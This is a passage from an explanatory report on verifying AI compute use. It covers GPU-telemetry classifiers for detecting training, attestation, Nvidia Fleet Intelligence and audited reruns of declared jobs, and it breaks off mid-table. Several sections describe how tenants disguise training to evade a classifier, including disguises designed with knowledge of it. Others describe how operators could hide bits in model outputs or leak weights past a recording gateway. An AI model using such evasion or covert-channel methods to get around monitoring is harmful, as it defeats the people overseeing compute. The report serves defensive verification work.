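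The rates also apply to 30-second windows. A chip that serves a model all day produces 2,880 consecutive windows, and at 3.06% about 88 of them would be misclassified as training. An auditor should judge a job by many windows, though that may not be enough if the errors cluster in a few kinds of work that resemble training throughout. The classifier gives a probability, so its user can also change the threshold for flagging training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to accept more false alarms to miss fewer training runs, and a cloud company to prefer the opposite. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common forbidden training is.

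When Rahman and Tajdari built the classifier from eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99.4% accurate on undisguised work. A classifier built from a single consumer GPU often fell below 50% accuracy on data-centre chips, so an operator shouldn't calibrate one on an engineer's desktop.

### Disguised workloads

A tenant might try to disguise training as permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari tested this in five rounds. In each round, they invented new disguises to exploit the classifier's weaknesses, then rebuilt the classifier with examples of those disguises. They ended up with 20 families of disguise. Once the classifier had been rebuilt with examples of a disguise, it detected every case of it.

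A real evader may use a disguise nobody has catalogued. The test simulates this by training the classifier on ordinary work and all but one family of disguises, then running it on the omitted family. The table gives the detection rates by general class.

| Class of disguise | Classifier that had seen no disguises | Classifier that had seen other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
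| Using less memory or imitating other work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combining methods on one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading the work over several GPUs in one server | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Using knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 43–87% |

The middle column shows that building a classifier only from normal workloads is not enough, because at least one disguise went completely undetected. Detection rates in the right-hand column are much higher. The average rate on unseen disguises was 95.2% excluding the families designed with knowledge of the classifier, and 92.2% including them.

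Both averages count every family equally, but an evader can choose the family that works best. Of the 18 families designed without knowledge of the classifier, it detected 15 at rates above 90%, and the lowest rate was 59.1%. The lowest rate matters more than the mean to an auditor facing a determined tenant, although the tenant would have to know or guess which disguise it belonged to. The high figures for several GPUs are more reassuring, because a large model needs many chips that constantly exchange data, and Rahman and Tajdari found that these exchanges help reveal training.

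The classifier performs worst against disguises designed with knowledge of it. The best of these got past the fourth-round classifier 94% of the time. After Rahman and Tajdari added examples of other attacks of this class and rebuilt the classifier, it detected 43% of cases in one family and 87% in the other. They describe this as a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier. That seems to understate the risk, because they have released their classifier publicly, and evaders could study it without stealing anything if an operator used that version. A regulator would have to build a private version from its own data, change it regularly, and assume that an evader who can test many disguises will eventually learn something about it.

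In the experiment, Rahman and Tajdari knew which runs were disguised and could add them to the classifier's training data the next day. A regulator would learn of a successful disguise only if something else exposed it, such as an employee who discloses it or an inconsistent job record. Rahman and Tajdari also designed both the disguises and the defence, so the unseen families of disguises may resemble one another more than a stranger's would.

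Most ways of disguising a training run slow it down or waste computing power on other work. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that this would make them uneconomic for the largest models. That is plausible, but they say future work should measure how much time and computing power would be lost. For a smaller run, a tenant might accept a job that takes three times as long.

### Whether energy use gives training away

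Rahman and Tajdari also argue that training has a physical mark that no disguise can remove. To process a token (a word or part of a word), a model that only answers questions makes one forward pass through its weights. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight and takes about twice as many operations. For a model in which every token uses all N weights, the usual estimates are:

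- inference: 2 × N operations per token
- training: 6 × N operations per token

Training takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same text. In their view, a developer can move the energy use around or train less, but can't make the two workloads use the same amount of energy without giving up the weight updates.

A model with 70 billion weights needs about 4.2 × 10^11 operations to train on one token and 1.4 × 10^11 to process one in an answer, so training on a million tokens takes as much arithmetic as serving three million. An observer with a power meter doesn't know how many tokens a chip has processed. If the meter shows the same energy for both workloads, the observer can't tell which one the chip ran.

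Energy use doesn't exactly track the number of calculations either. When a model writes an answer one token at a time, the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, so this kind of inference often draws less power. Rahman and Tajdari cite a study of Microsoft's data centres that found inference used less power than training. The difference holds on average, but their own measurements show that it often disappears. They ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100 and measured arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations per byte moved to or from memory. It fell within the range for training in 101 configurations (35%), including some that read long prompts or classified images in large batches.

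Rahman and Tajdari conclude from this that a classifier has to look at how the readings change over time. The version they recommend for use first decides whether a workload is AI, then whether it is training. For the second decision, they removed the average levels of power, memory and clock speed, and kept the rhythms and patterns. They did add total energy to the features for mixed training and inference, and it may have helped, but the high accuracy doesn't prove the energy argument.

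A trustworthy token count would make the argument much stronger. An operator that runs a model service and bills by the token could estimate how much energy those tokens should have taken, and ask the tenant to explain energy use far above that estimate. The tenant might be training a model, generating text for its own use, or running a model that reasons at length before giving a short answer.

Energy use is more useful for checking a specific claim. The usual data-centre H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 512 of them at full power for nine days would use about 77 megawatt-hours, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers. If the operator's meters recorded a small fraction of that, either the job record showing nine days of training is wrong or the chips were mostly idle during the run.

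The accuracy of the chips' own readings is uncertain. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Nvidia gives no accuracy figure for the total-energy counter on the GA100, the processor in its A100. The ±5% that Nvidia states for power readings applies to two much older generations. Rahman and Tajdari compared the power counter on one desktop machine with a smart plug at the wall. For ordinary workloads, each extra watt on the counter corresponded to 0.97 of a watt at the wall, but individual readings scattered by about 38 watts.

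The plug also captured the power used by the rest of the computer, which the GPU's counters missed. That was 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts under some of the disguises, because they kept the main processor busy. A meter that the tenant doesn't control can therefore help expose a disguise as well as check the counters, though one desktop is weak evidence of what a meter would show on a rack of servers.

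### Limits of the counter study

Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs at once, all in one server, while the tenant in Malaysia has about 100 such servers. They expect training across servers to be at least as recognisable because it requires so much communication, and their results on eight GPUs suggest this too. But a different kind of network connects the servers, and large-scale serving also uses it. No one has repeated the test on a bigger cluster, so the 99.6% has been shown only for small ones. The largest model they trained had 70 billion weights, and the largest developers now use much bigger models.

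The study's sample also lacked some of the work that fills real data centres, including services with many simultaneous users, bulk data processing and predictive analytics, so the false-positive rate in a commercial data centre could be well above 3%. Leaving out busy services is a problem because auditors most need to distinguish those from training. All the disguises tested used PyTorch, and an engineer who writes low-level code for the chip might find others. The study covered only Nvidia GPUs released since 2020, so its results don't apply directly to Google's or Huawei's chips.

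The results also assume that nobody tampers with the counters. Rahman and Tajdari write that a working system would need three hardware protections: a way to read the counters that the monitored party can't alter, a signature on the readings so that nobody can substitute old or invented ones, and a check that the monitoring software itself is genuine. Without them, someone who controls the server can return false readings that raise no suspicion.

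They consider two kinds of evader. A tenant that controls only its own programs can't easily change the counters, because the operator runs the system underneath. An operator hiding training from a regulator controls everything, so the regulator needs the hardware protections. The Malaysian tenant is a customer, but here it is in the operator's position, because the auditor would get the nine counters from software the tenant administers.

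The auditor also arrives after the event, and the counters show only a chip's current state, so the auditor depends on readings that somebody saved at the time. If the tenant's monitoring system stored an average every minute instead of a reading every second, most of the rhythms that the classifier relies on would be lost. Rahman and Tajdari tested different window lengths but not slower readings. For March, the auditor will probably have only the operator's power records, which are far less detailed.

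### Wave and timing probes

Other researchers have tried to learn more from the chip by taking more detailed measurements. The Wave method uses Nsight Compute, an Nvidia tool for analysing each small piece of code as it runs on a GPU. Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave uses 24 counters to tell families of inference workload apart with 87–93% accuracy. That isn't comparable with their own 98.2% accuracy at separating training from everything else, because the tasks are different.

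They also put Wave's overhead at 1,200–5,300%, which means that a job takes 13 to 54 times as long. That is too slow for running a data centre, but an inspector might accept it for a spot check, and the project's published code suggests a similar use. sept-usc's *Wave* tests whether a served model is at least, or at most, as large as someone claims. The amount of arithmetic in each step depends on the model's dimensions, so the software searches for a model that would break the claim and still fit the readings, and accepts the claim if it finds none. The test of minimum size needs only two tokens of output. A customer could use that test to check that it is getting the large model it paid for, and an inspector could use the test of maximum size to check a limit, but neither would learn whether the same chips also trained anything.

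Monfared and colleagues start from the opposite difficulty. They assume that neither the server nor the GPU is trustworthy, so every counter might be false. Their solution is to give the chip a task and time it from outside. If the chip is already busy with something else, the answer takes longer. They built four such probes:

- a hash puzzle that the chip solves by trial and error, which loads its memory and general-purpose cores
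- a chain of calculations that has to run in order, which loads the general-purpose cores
- a puzzle made of large matrix multiplications, which loads the specialised cores that do most AI work
- a test of whether a large block of random data is still in the GPU's own memory

The memory test works because a GPU reads its own memory much faster than it reads the server's. The inspector first fills part of the GPU's memory with random data. Then, at unpredictable times up to two minutes apart, the inspector sends a new number, which the GPU must combine with the stored data to return a short result. If someone has moved the data out to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. On an H100 with a 60-gigabyte block, this caused a delay of more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to detect. A language model with 72 billion weights took up so much memory that part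 of the block no longer fit on the GPU, which also caused a detectable delay.

The other three probes also slowed down when language models were running on the same chip, generally more for larger models. But they have to run continuously, which raises power use and takes computing time away from the customer. The memory test causes almost no slowdown, but it occupies 60 of the 80 gigabytes of memory on a standard H100, and few customers would pay for a chip with so little memory left.

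These probes detect only that a chip is busy or its memory is full. Rahman and Tajdari describe the work as training detection, but Monfared and colleagues ran their probes alongside inference and didn't test whether they could tell inference from training. They also set no formal thresholds and gave no false-positive or detection rates. Their method would suit an agreement under which an operator promises to leave certain chips unused, because any heavy use would then be a violation. The auditor in Malaysia has no such promise to check, and the probes can't detect past use.

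### An activity without a program's name

Even perfect telemetry would not settle whether an operator is running the software company's training program or a lawful rival program. Both multiply large matrices, and on Nvidia chips both probably call the same Nvidia libraries to do it. If they train the same model with the same settings, the chips will draw about the same power with about the same timing, and the classifier will correctly label both as training.

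In principle, an auditor could make a closer comparison by recording a trace of version 4.3 of the restricted program on a test machine and looking for a similar trace from the tenant's chips. *ShadowScope* (2025) discusses methods that compare the behaviour of GPU code with a trusted reference from known good runs. These methods are meant to protect the code from attacks, so the defender knows which code should be running. The auditor has less information, because the trace also depends on the model, the number of chips and the batch size, which the auditor doesn't know. A match might mean only that the two runs do similar arithmetic, and the auditor would have to test rival programs under the same conditions to find out.

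Telemetry can rule out a restricted program more easily than it can identify one, because different programs can produce similar loads. The tenant's job logs don't cover the 108 days from 1 March to 16 June. If the operator's power records show that the servers were close to idle for that whole period, nobody did a large run there with any software, although a short test on a few chips could have gone unnoticed. If the records show weeks of heavy load, the cause could have been version 4.3, a lawful competitor's program or a weather simulation.

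## Having the operator prove what runs

Telemetry can't identify the program that chips are running, but the operator who started it can. An auditor can ask the operator for a declaration and for evidence that would be hard to forge, such as a hardware-signed record of the software that was loaded or a rerun of some of the declared jobs. The parties have to arrange this before the jobs start, so it can't verify runs that have already happened.

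On a managed service, the operator can declare the jobs. The Malaysian tenant installs its own software, so the tenant would have to declare its jobs, and the operator would supply any evidence from the building and the network.

### Attestation step by step

Attestation produces a signed statement, rooted in hardware, of which software a machine loaded. Products differ in the details, but most follow these steps:

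1. The chip maker puts a secret key inside each chip, where software can't read it, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. This key is the hardware root.
2. When the machine starts, a small piece of permanent code hashes the next component, usually firmware, and records the hash before starting it. The recorded hash is called a measurement.
3. Each component measures the next one in the same way, up through the operating system and drivers, and on some systems the applications too.
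4. The auditor sends the machine a random number that nobody could have predicted.
5. The chip signs the measurements together with that number.
6. The auditor checks the certificate, the signature and the number, then compares each measurement with a list of approved values.

Without a new random number for each check, the operator could send a statement saved last month, when the machine was running something else.

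A chip has little protected space for measurements, so many systems combine them into one running value:

new value = H(old value, H(component))

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Software can extend the value but can't set it, so a program that starts later can't erase the record of an earlier one without restarting the machine. The auditor also needs the machine's log of what it loaded, to recalculate the running value. If the result differs from the value that the chip signed, the log is incomplete or false.

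Suppose the tenant's servers had measured every container image before starting it. A log entry for research-base, confirmed by the signed value, would prove that the server had loaded that image since its last restart, but not that anyone had used the restricted package inside. Because the server measures the image only when loading it, the measurement wouldn't change if an intruder later used a bug to take over the running program.

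#### Updates and approved values

A driver update that fixes one bug changes the driver's hash as completely as a new driver would. If the operator updates 100 servers before anyone updates the list of approved values, all 100 will fail verification. The auditor can avoid this by getting the new values from the supplier beforehand. Nvidia, for example, generates reference values whenever it builds a new version of its GPU firmware.

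Deciding when to remove an old value is harder. If the list keeps a version with a known security flaw, an operator can run that version and still pass, but if the auditor removes it at once, every operator that hasn't yet updated will fail. Giving operators a few weeks to update seems reasonable. The auditor should also report an unknown value separately from a bad signature, since an ordinary update could explain only the unknown value.

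#### Programs that run other programs

The Python interpreter has the same hash whether it goes on to run a weather model or the restricted program. Attesting the interpreter therefore gives no evidence of which code it later ran. The same is true of a model server that can load any weights file, or a container system that can start any image.

To fix this, the machine can measure every script and weights file before loading it, or load only files from a signed package. Requiring signatures has the same drawback as any approved list on a research cluster, because engineers would need new signatures all day. Measuring every file interferes less with their work, but it gives the auditor thousands of unfamiliar hashes, and the auditor still needs the files they were computed from.

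### Encrypted execution

Encrypted execution, which suppliers usually call confidential computing, protects a tenant's work from the company that owns the machine. The processor encrypts the memory of the tenant's virtual machine with a key that never leaves the chip, so the operator's administrators see only scrambled data. The H100 GPU has a mode that extends this protection by blocking outside access to the GPU's memory and encrypting the data it exchanges with the virtual machine.

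Encryption makes a memory search much harder, but the hardware that encrypts the memory can also measure the virtual machine when it starts and sign the result. Tenants rely on that signature themselves to check what software is on the machine before sending it secret data. They can give the same signed statement to an auditor, who learns which image started without seeing any of the data.

The auditor still has to know what the image contains and whether it can fetch more code after it starts. In laboratory tests, people with physical access to servers have defeated such protections, so the evidence is weaker when the suspected party controls the building.

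### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to handle requests that need a larger model than an iPhone or Mac can run. It is a useful example because Apple publishes the approved values.

Apple records the measurements of each software release for these servers in a public log. It can add entries, but outsiders could detect any change to existing ones. Before sending a request, the user's device checks signed statements from the servers. It then encrypts the request so that only servers running a release in the log can read it. If Apple put a special version on one server to spy on one customer, that server couldn't read the customer's requests unless Apple published the version's measurements in the log.

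In October 2024, Apple published a security guide and tools that let outsiders run the server software on their own Macs. It also released the source code of several important components and offered up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. A researcher can calculate the measurements of a published release and compare them with the log. The design also limits the interpreter problem, because the servers accept only code that Apple has signed as part of a release, and administrators cannot log in and start other software.

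Few operators could copy this arrangement. Apple designs the chips, writes the server software and makes the devices that check the statements. A cloud company that rents out its servers can't publish its tenants' software. An iPhone user also needs to know less than an auditor does, only what runs on the server that will process the request. The signed statement doesn't cover any other servers Apple may own.

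### Reproducible builds

The log can show that a server runs the same release that researchers have downloaded, but someone still has to find out what the release does. The easiest way is to read its source code. But machines run compiled files, so an inspector who has read the source also needs to know that the compiled files were built from it.

With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same file, bit for bit. Developers have to keep build dates and folder names out of the compiled files and fix the version of every package that the build downloads. The inspector reads the source, builds it on an independent machine, and compares the hash of the result with the measurement in the attestation. If they match, the inspector has connected the source to the program that the operator's machine loaded.

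In the Malaysian case, a neutral expert could use this method on both sides' software. Building the software company's source would show that the hashes on the reference list came from the company's own code. The expert could also build the tenant's source to confirm that a training image contains only what the expert has read.

The method works less well for the parts of AI software that run closest to the chip. Nvidia distributes some of its main libraries without source code, so an inspector can hash them but can't rebuild them. A faulty or malicious compiler is also a problem, because every rebuild that uses it would contain the same fault and the hashes would still match. Apple released the source code for only some components of Private Cloud Compute, so researchers have to study the compiled files of the others.

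### Nvidia Fleet Intelligence

Many operators outside the United States will soon have to run attestation software. On 30 November 2026, shortly after the US rule on remote access took effect, Nvidia announced an expansion of its export-compliance programme. It will require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool is free and already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

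TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave neither a start date for the requirement nor the method it will use to verify locations. Nvidia has also disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

To use Fleet Intelligence, an operator installs a small program called an agent on each server. The agent collects measurements such as power, temperature and utilisation, and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The agent can't change the server's settings, and Nvidia has published its source code so that operators can check what it sends.

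The agent also obtains signed measurements from each GPU every day or on request. It sends them to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares them with the reference values and returns a pass or a fail. A pass means the GPU is genuine and its measured configuration matches what Nvidia expects.

This test wouldn't work on the 800 H100s in Malaysia. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, and it provides only monitoring for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Nvidia's installation notes also limit this attestation to machines that are not in confidential-computing mode, so a tenant who used encrypted execution would need a different tool to supply signed evidence.

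#### Identity and location are not workload evidence

Nvidia says the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", as Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports. The location is approximate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. Even an approximate location could help reveal that somebody had moved a chip from Malaysia to China. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after shipment to check that the products are still there.

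But the US rule also covers chips that never move, and TecnoAndroid points out that a chip's location doesn't establish who benefits from its computing power. The operator's customer records are better evidence of who does.

Fleet Intelligence is even less useful for finding a particular program. Its integrity check covers the GPU's firmware and configuration but not the tenant's containers, so a newer GPU would pass whether it was running version 4.3, a competitor's product or nothing.

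The monitoring data could be more useful, because it includes some of the counters that Rahman and Tajdari used to detect training. However, Nvidia says that the integrity measurements are signed but doesn't say whether the monitoring data is.

Fleet Intelligence also requires a great deal of trust in Nvidia, which makes the chip, certifies its key, produces the reference values and runs the service that compares them. The software company and the tenant could probably both accept this, since neither has much reason to think Nvidia would favor the other. The arrangement is more awkward for an export audit, because US lawmakers are questioning Nvidia about whether its chips reached China in violation of the controls.

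### Checking declared workloads

An operator can also declare its jobs and let an auditor repeat some of them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway that would record all traffic between an AI cluster and the outside world. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper for MIRI, adds the equipment and procedures for rerunning the jobs. The intended users are rival states that don't trust each other's chips.

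The process would work as follows:

1. The operator cuts every connection between the cluster and the outside world except the cables that pass through the gateway. Guards and sensors check that it stays that way.
2. The gateway overwrites parts of each packet's header that someone could use to carry a hidden message, and sends the packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't easily carry one either.
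3. The gateway hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends the auditor only the hashes. The operator stores the contents.
4. The operator writes a manifest, which lists the jobs it claims to have run and the hashes that belong to each.
5. Later, the auditor picks some hashes at random. The operator gives the matching contents, with the details needed to repeat the job, to a group of isolated machines inside the data centre.
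6. These machines check the contents against the hashes, rerun the job and compare the outputs. They also check whether the job complied with the agreement, then release a very short answer.

The auditor has the hashes before the operator learns which ones it must explain, so the operator can't invent new contents to make its activity look more innocent.

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token of a model's answer, and the cluster sends a 120-token answer followed by a 70-token one. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second, and the remaining 40 tokens go into the next hash. To explain the first hash, the operator has to supply both users' questions, both answers and the point in the packets where the first answer ends and the second begins.

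If each hash covered too few packets, the auditor could work out what the users received. A model typically chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If a hash covered one token in a predictable format, the auditor could hash all 200,000 possibilities and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that hashing 100 packets at a time would remove this risk.

#### How many jobs to rerun

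If a fraction p of the records is false, and the auditor reruns n records chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

This assumes that rerunning a false record always exposes it.

| Records rerun | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 3,200 | Over 99.9% | 95.9% |

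The formula doesn't include the size of the cluster, so checking takes a smaller share of the cluster's compute as the cluster grows. Reruns are much less effective at catching rare violations. If an agreement prohibits a single answer to a single question, and the cluster gives a billion answers, 3,200 reruns will almost certainly miss it.

A large training run should be easier to catch. The nine-day job on 512 chips would account for about 3.1% of the Malaysian tenant's chip time between March and August. If the tenant had declared all its chip time and the auditor had rerun 100 equal slices of it, there would have been about a 96% chance that at least one fell within that job.

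The gateway records traffic, but a training run may send very little out of the cluster until it finishes, so an auditor who picked hashes at random could easily pick only chatbot answers. The manifest therefore has to cover the chips' time as well as their traffic. Cankaya suggests comparing the declared jobs with the work the hardware could have done and treating a large amount of unexplained capacity as suspicious. He also says monitoring training needs either a perimeter around the whole training cluster or extra recording equipment on its internal network, which carries far more data.

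Rerunning a training job also takes a lot of compute. If the tenant saved a checkpoint every two hours, the nine-day job would have 108 segments. The auditor could load one checkpoint, repeat the next two hours of training on the declared data, and compare the result with the following checkpoint. Each segment would take 1,024 chip-hours. Rerunning five would take almost 5% of the original run's chip-hours, and the auditor would need either many chips or a long time.

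#### What recording would cost

Cankaya and colleagues estimated the cost of storing a year of outgoing traffic from a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. They assumed that every token would leave in its own packet with about 200 bytes of formatting, which gives 40 gigabytes of traffic a second, or about 1,260 petabytes a year. Storing this on 28-terabyte drives at €500 each would cost the operator about €22.5 million, which they put at less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

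With one hash per packet, the auditor would have to store another 200 petabytes. The estimate of the amount of data is deliberately high, since real services can put several tokens in a packet and operators can compress what they store. But the €22.5 million covers only bare drives, not the servers, electricity and spare copies that reliable storage needs. At the same rates, a year of traffic from 800 chips would fill about 360 drives and cost €180,000.

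Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept the whole system only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Storage could easily fit within that. The cost of guarding the site, filtering its power lines and running the isolated machines is much less certain.

Nobody has yet tested the gateway in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues' Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times too slow for one 100-gigabit link. They have good reasons to expect purpose-built hardware to be fast enough. Other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 gigabits a second, and the German stock exchange already records and timestamps its traffic with similar equipment. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

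#### Why an honest rerun can differ

A rerun of an honest job may produce a different output, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of addition. For example, if a chip that keeps only four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001.

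AI chips perform enormous numbers of such additions. Their order can depend on the type of chip, the software version, how the operator divides the model among chips, and how many requests the chips process together. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks next when two are almost equally likely. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the answer may differ too.

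One solution is to accept small differences and judge whether they are plausible. Rinberg and colleagues (2025) reran a model with the same random seed and tested how much hidden information an operator could put into the answers without failing the check. Cankaya and colleagues report that with Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with about 30 billion weights, an operator could hide at most roughly 0.1 bits per token, which is less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum of about 17 bits. The false-positive rate was 1 in 10,000, so a million checks of honest output would still produce about 100 alarms, and an auditor shouldn't treat one alarm as a violation.

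A tenth of a bit per token adds up across a large cluster. With 200,000 chips working at full capacity, the leftover space would carry about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. On the same assumptions, the 800 chips in Malaysia would need about 19 months. Both figures are worst cases because they assume the operator controls every answer. Even so, they show why Cankaya and colleagues consider hidden information in the outputs the largest remaining gap in their design. An operator who used fake hardware failures as a signal could send only about a kilobit a day from the larger cluster.

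The other solution is to make the rerun match exactly. Cankaya wants operators to log the type of chip, the exact weights, how the model is divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chips process together. Only the batch size changes while the model is serving users, and it is a single whole number, so it adds little to the log. With this information, a rerun can repeat the additions in their original order. Cankaya has written an emulator that does this for a 4-billion-weight model, but he hasn't optimised it for speed.

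Exact reruns may soon be practical for ordinary services. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published code for its V4 model that gives the same result at any batch size, supposedly with little loss of speed. If operators widely adopt such methods, the figure of 0.1 bits per token will be out of date. For now, an auditor should ask whether the operator logged everything an exact rerun needs, because nobody can reliably reconstruct a missing batch size months later.

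#### When outputs don't match

If the operator can't supply contents that match a hash, it has failed the check. A mismatch in the rerun is harder to interpret, because the cause may be a false declaration, a bug in the evaluation software, or a cosmic ray that changed a bit in memory. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the auditor treated every technical fault as cheating. But the checks would deter nobody if the operator could explain away every mismatch as a fault.

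He therefore wants the parties to measure the normal error rate in advance and agree on how to investigate anything unusual. They should first repeat the rerun on a different machine, since a random memory error is unlikely to occur twice. If the mismatch remains, the operator could provide more data from before and after the disputed job. Each step reveals more of the operator's business, so the parties need to agree in advance on how far an investigation can go.

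### Which parties have to trust which machines

Attestation between states requires them to trust the chip, but a government that suspects another of cheating may also suspect it of altering the chips or obtaining the signing keys. Cankaya mentions that researchers have hidden a flaw in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, and that inspectors would struggle to find such a flaw even with an electron microscope. He recommends that the field largely stop trying to build a complex chip that two rival states can both trust.

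In his design, each side trusts only its own equipment. Simple glass splitters copy the light in the fibre-optic cables, so the operator receives everything the auditor receives and can confirm that only hashes have left the building. For the reruns, the parties put at least three small clusters inside the data centre, including one the operator trusts, one the auditor trusts, and one supplied by a third party. All the clusters receive the same data, and no answer leaves unless every cluster produces it.

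Most of the computing in a rerun can be done on ordinary AI chips that the auditor doesn't trust. A small, simple device that the auditor does trust gives these chips the inputs but withholds the output the operator claimed. A compromised chip then can't just return that output, and has to do the calculation to get the right answer.

Researchers at Oxford have been working towards a data centre that rival states can verify together. Harack and colleagues (2025), of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed "digital perimeters", which commit the operator to a record of a cluster's traffic, and Cankaya and colleagues built on that idea. In another Oxford paper, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) examined ways to check chips during design and manufacture, and concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A mutually verified data centre would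 therefore need overlapping checks and guards from both sides, and nobody appears to have built one.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually remove the need for the isolated clusters. They let an operator prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private data behind it. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a 13-billion-weight model. At that speed, 300 proofs would take almost three days, which might be acceptable for a small sample. But these proofs work with whole numbers, and reproducing a chip's exact rounding inside one is still unsolved.

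| Method | What the auditor has to trust | What it can establish | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The chip maker and its keys | Which measured components loaded | Available, but coverage varies by chip |
| Encrypted execution with attestation | The chip maker and the physical security of the server | Which image the tenant started | Available if the tenant uses it |
| Public release log | The chip maker and the people who inspect the releases | That a server runs a published release | Apple introduced it in 2024 |
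| Reproducible build | The compiler and whoever reads the source | That a program came from that source | Practical for much open-source software |
| Fleet Intelligence | Nvidia | A chip's identity, approximate location and condition | Available; attestation on newer chips only |
| Recorded traffic and reruns | The auditor's own equipment and the guards at the site | That declared jobs produced the recorded outputs | A design with a software simulation |
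| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | That a stated calculation gave a stated result | Research, and still slow |

The software company and the tenant could settle without the kind of system that rival states would need. The tenant could agree to run training jobs only from images that a neutral expert had examined, and to use the H100's confidential mode to supply a signed measurement of each virtual machine. The virtual machine would have to refuse any training code that wasn't in the examined image. Both sides would have to trust Nvidia. The tenant's engineers would also have to wait for the expert to approve each new image, so the company might offer to limit the arrangement to jobs on more than, say, 64 chips.

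A treaty would need the recording system or something like it, and the system's weakest part may be the building. A computer can leak data by radio or through its power supply without the gateway recording it. Cankaya thinks defenders can realistically reduce such leaks to less than a few kilobits a second, but not to zero. At one kilobit a second, a one-terabyte model would take more than 250 years to leak, but the answer to a short question would take a few seconds.

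## Checking for split workloads and undeclared machines

Guards and recording equipment at one building don't show an auditor what happens in another. Every search, measurement and rerun described so far is similarly limited, because it starts from a list of machines and misses any that aren't on it. In the Malaysian case, the operator supplied a list of 100 servers. Suppose the tenant also rents 25 servers from an operator in Indonesia and runs version 4.3 of the restricted program only there. The auditor could search the 100 servers perfectly and write an accurate report without finding the program.

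A tenant who wants to hide the program will choose a server that isn't on the list, where even a perfect search of the list would miss it. The search would have had an 80% chance of reaching the program if the tenant had put it on one of the 125 listed servers at random.

A list can fail in three ways:

- **Undeclared jobs:** the server is on the list, but somebody left a job out of its records.
- **Divided jobs:** several operators each run part of one job, and each part looks too small to matter.
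- **Undeclared machines:** nobody told the auditor that the servers exist.

### Declared and undeclared uses

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks. The first is to check that the declared uses of AI chips are accurate and comply with the rules, for example by rerunning some of the jobs. The second is to check that the declarations are complete. The auditor has to account for all large uses of the known machines and establish that nobody has hidden other machines, whether in a separate building, in an unlisted part of a known data centre or in many small collections.

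A violator will exploit the auditor's weakest check. If reruns would expose 95% of false declarations but the auditor has only a 20% chance of noticing hidden machines, the chance of catching a well-informed violator is about 20%. Small violations of both kinds can also add up to a large one. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check at, say, half the overall limit to account for this. That is low enough for a job split into two parts, but a job split into ten would need a threshold of a tenth of the limit.

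To find undeclared jobs on known machines, Baker and colleagues, like Cankaya, would look for chip time that the declared jobs don't explain. Declared jobs that seem needlessly slow, or chips that draw more power than those jobs require, would suggest that a job is missing from the list. If the accounting were accurate only to within 5%, it could miss the nine-day job in Malaysia, which took 3.1% of the tenant's chip time. Baker and colleagues expect outside sensors to work best where a small undeclared share is acceptable. That may be the case under a treaty on very large training runs, but not under a licence that forbids even a single run.

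### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each a set of methods that could in principle cover both tasks, so one layer could catch what another missed. The table shows separately what each layer could reveal about software and about hidden machines.

| Layer | Software | Undeclared machines |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of the code, data and models used | No direct evidence, though chips could refuse to run unapproved work |
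| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared job | Nothing where there is no tap |
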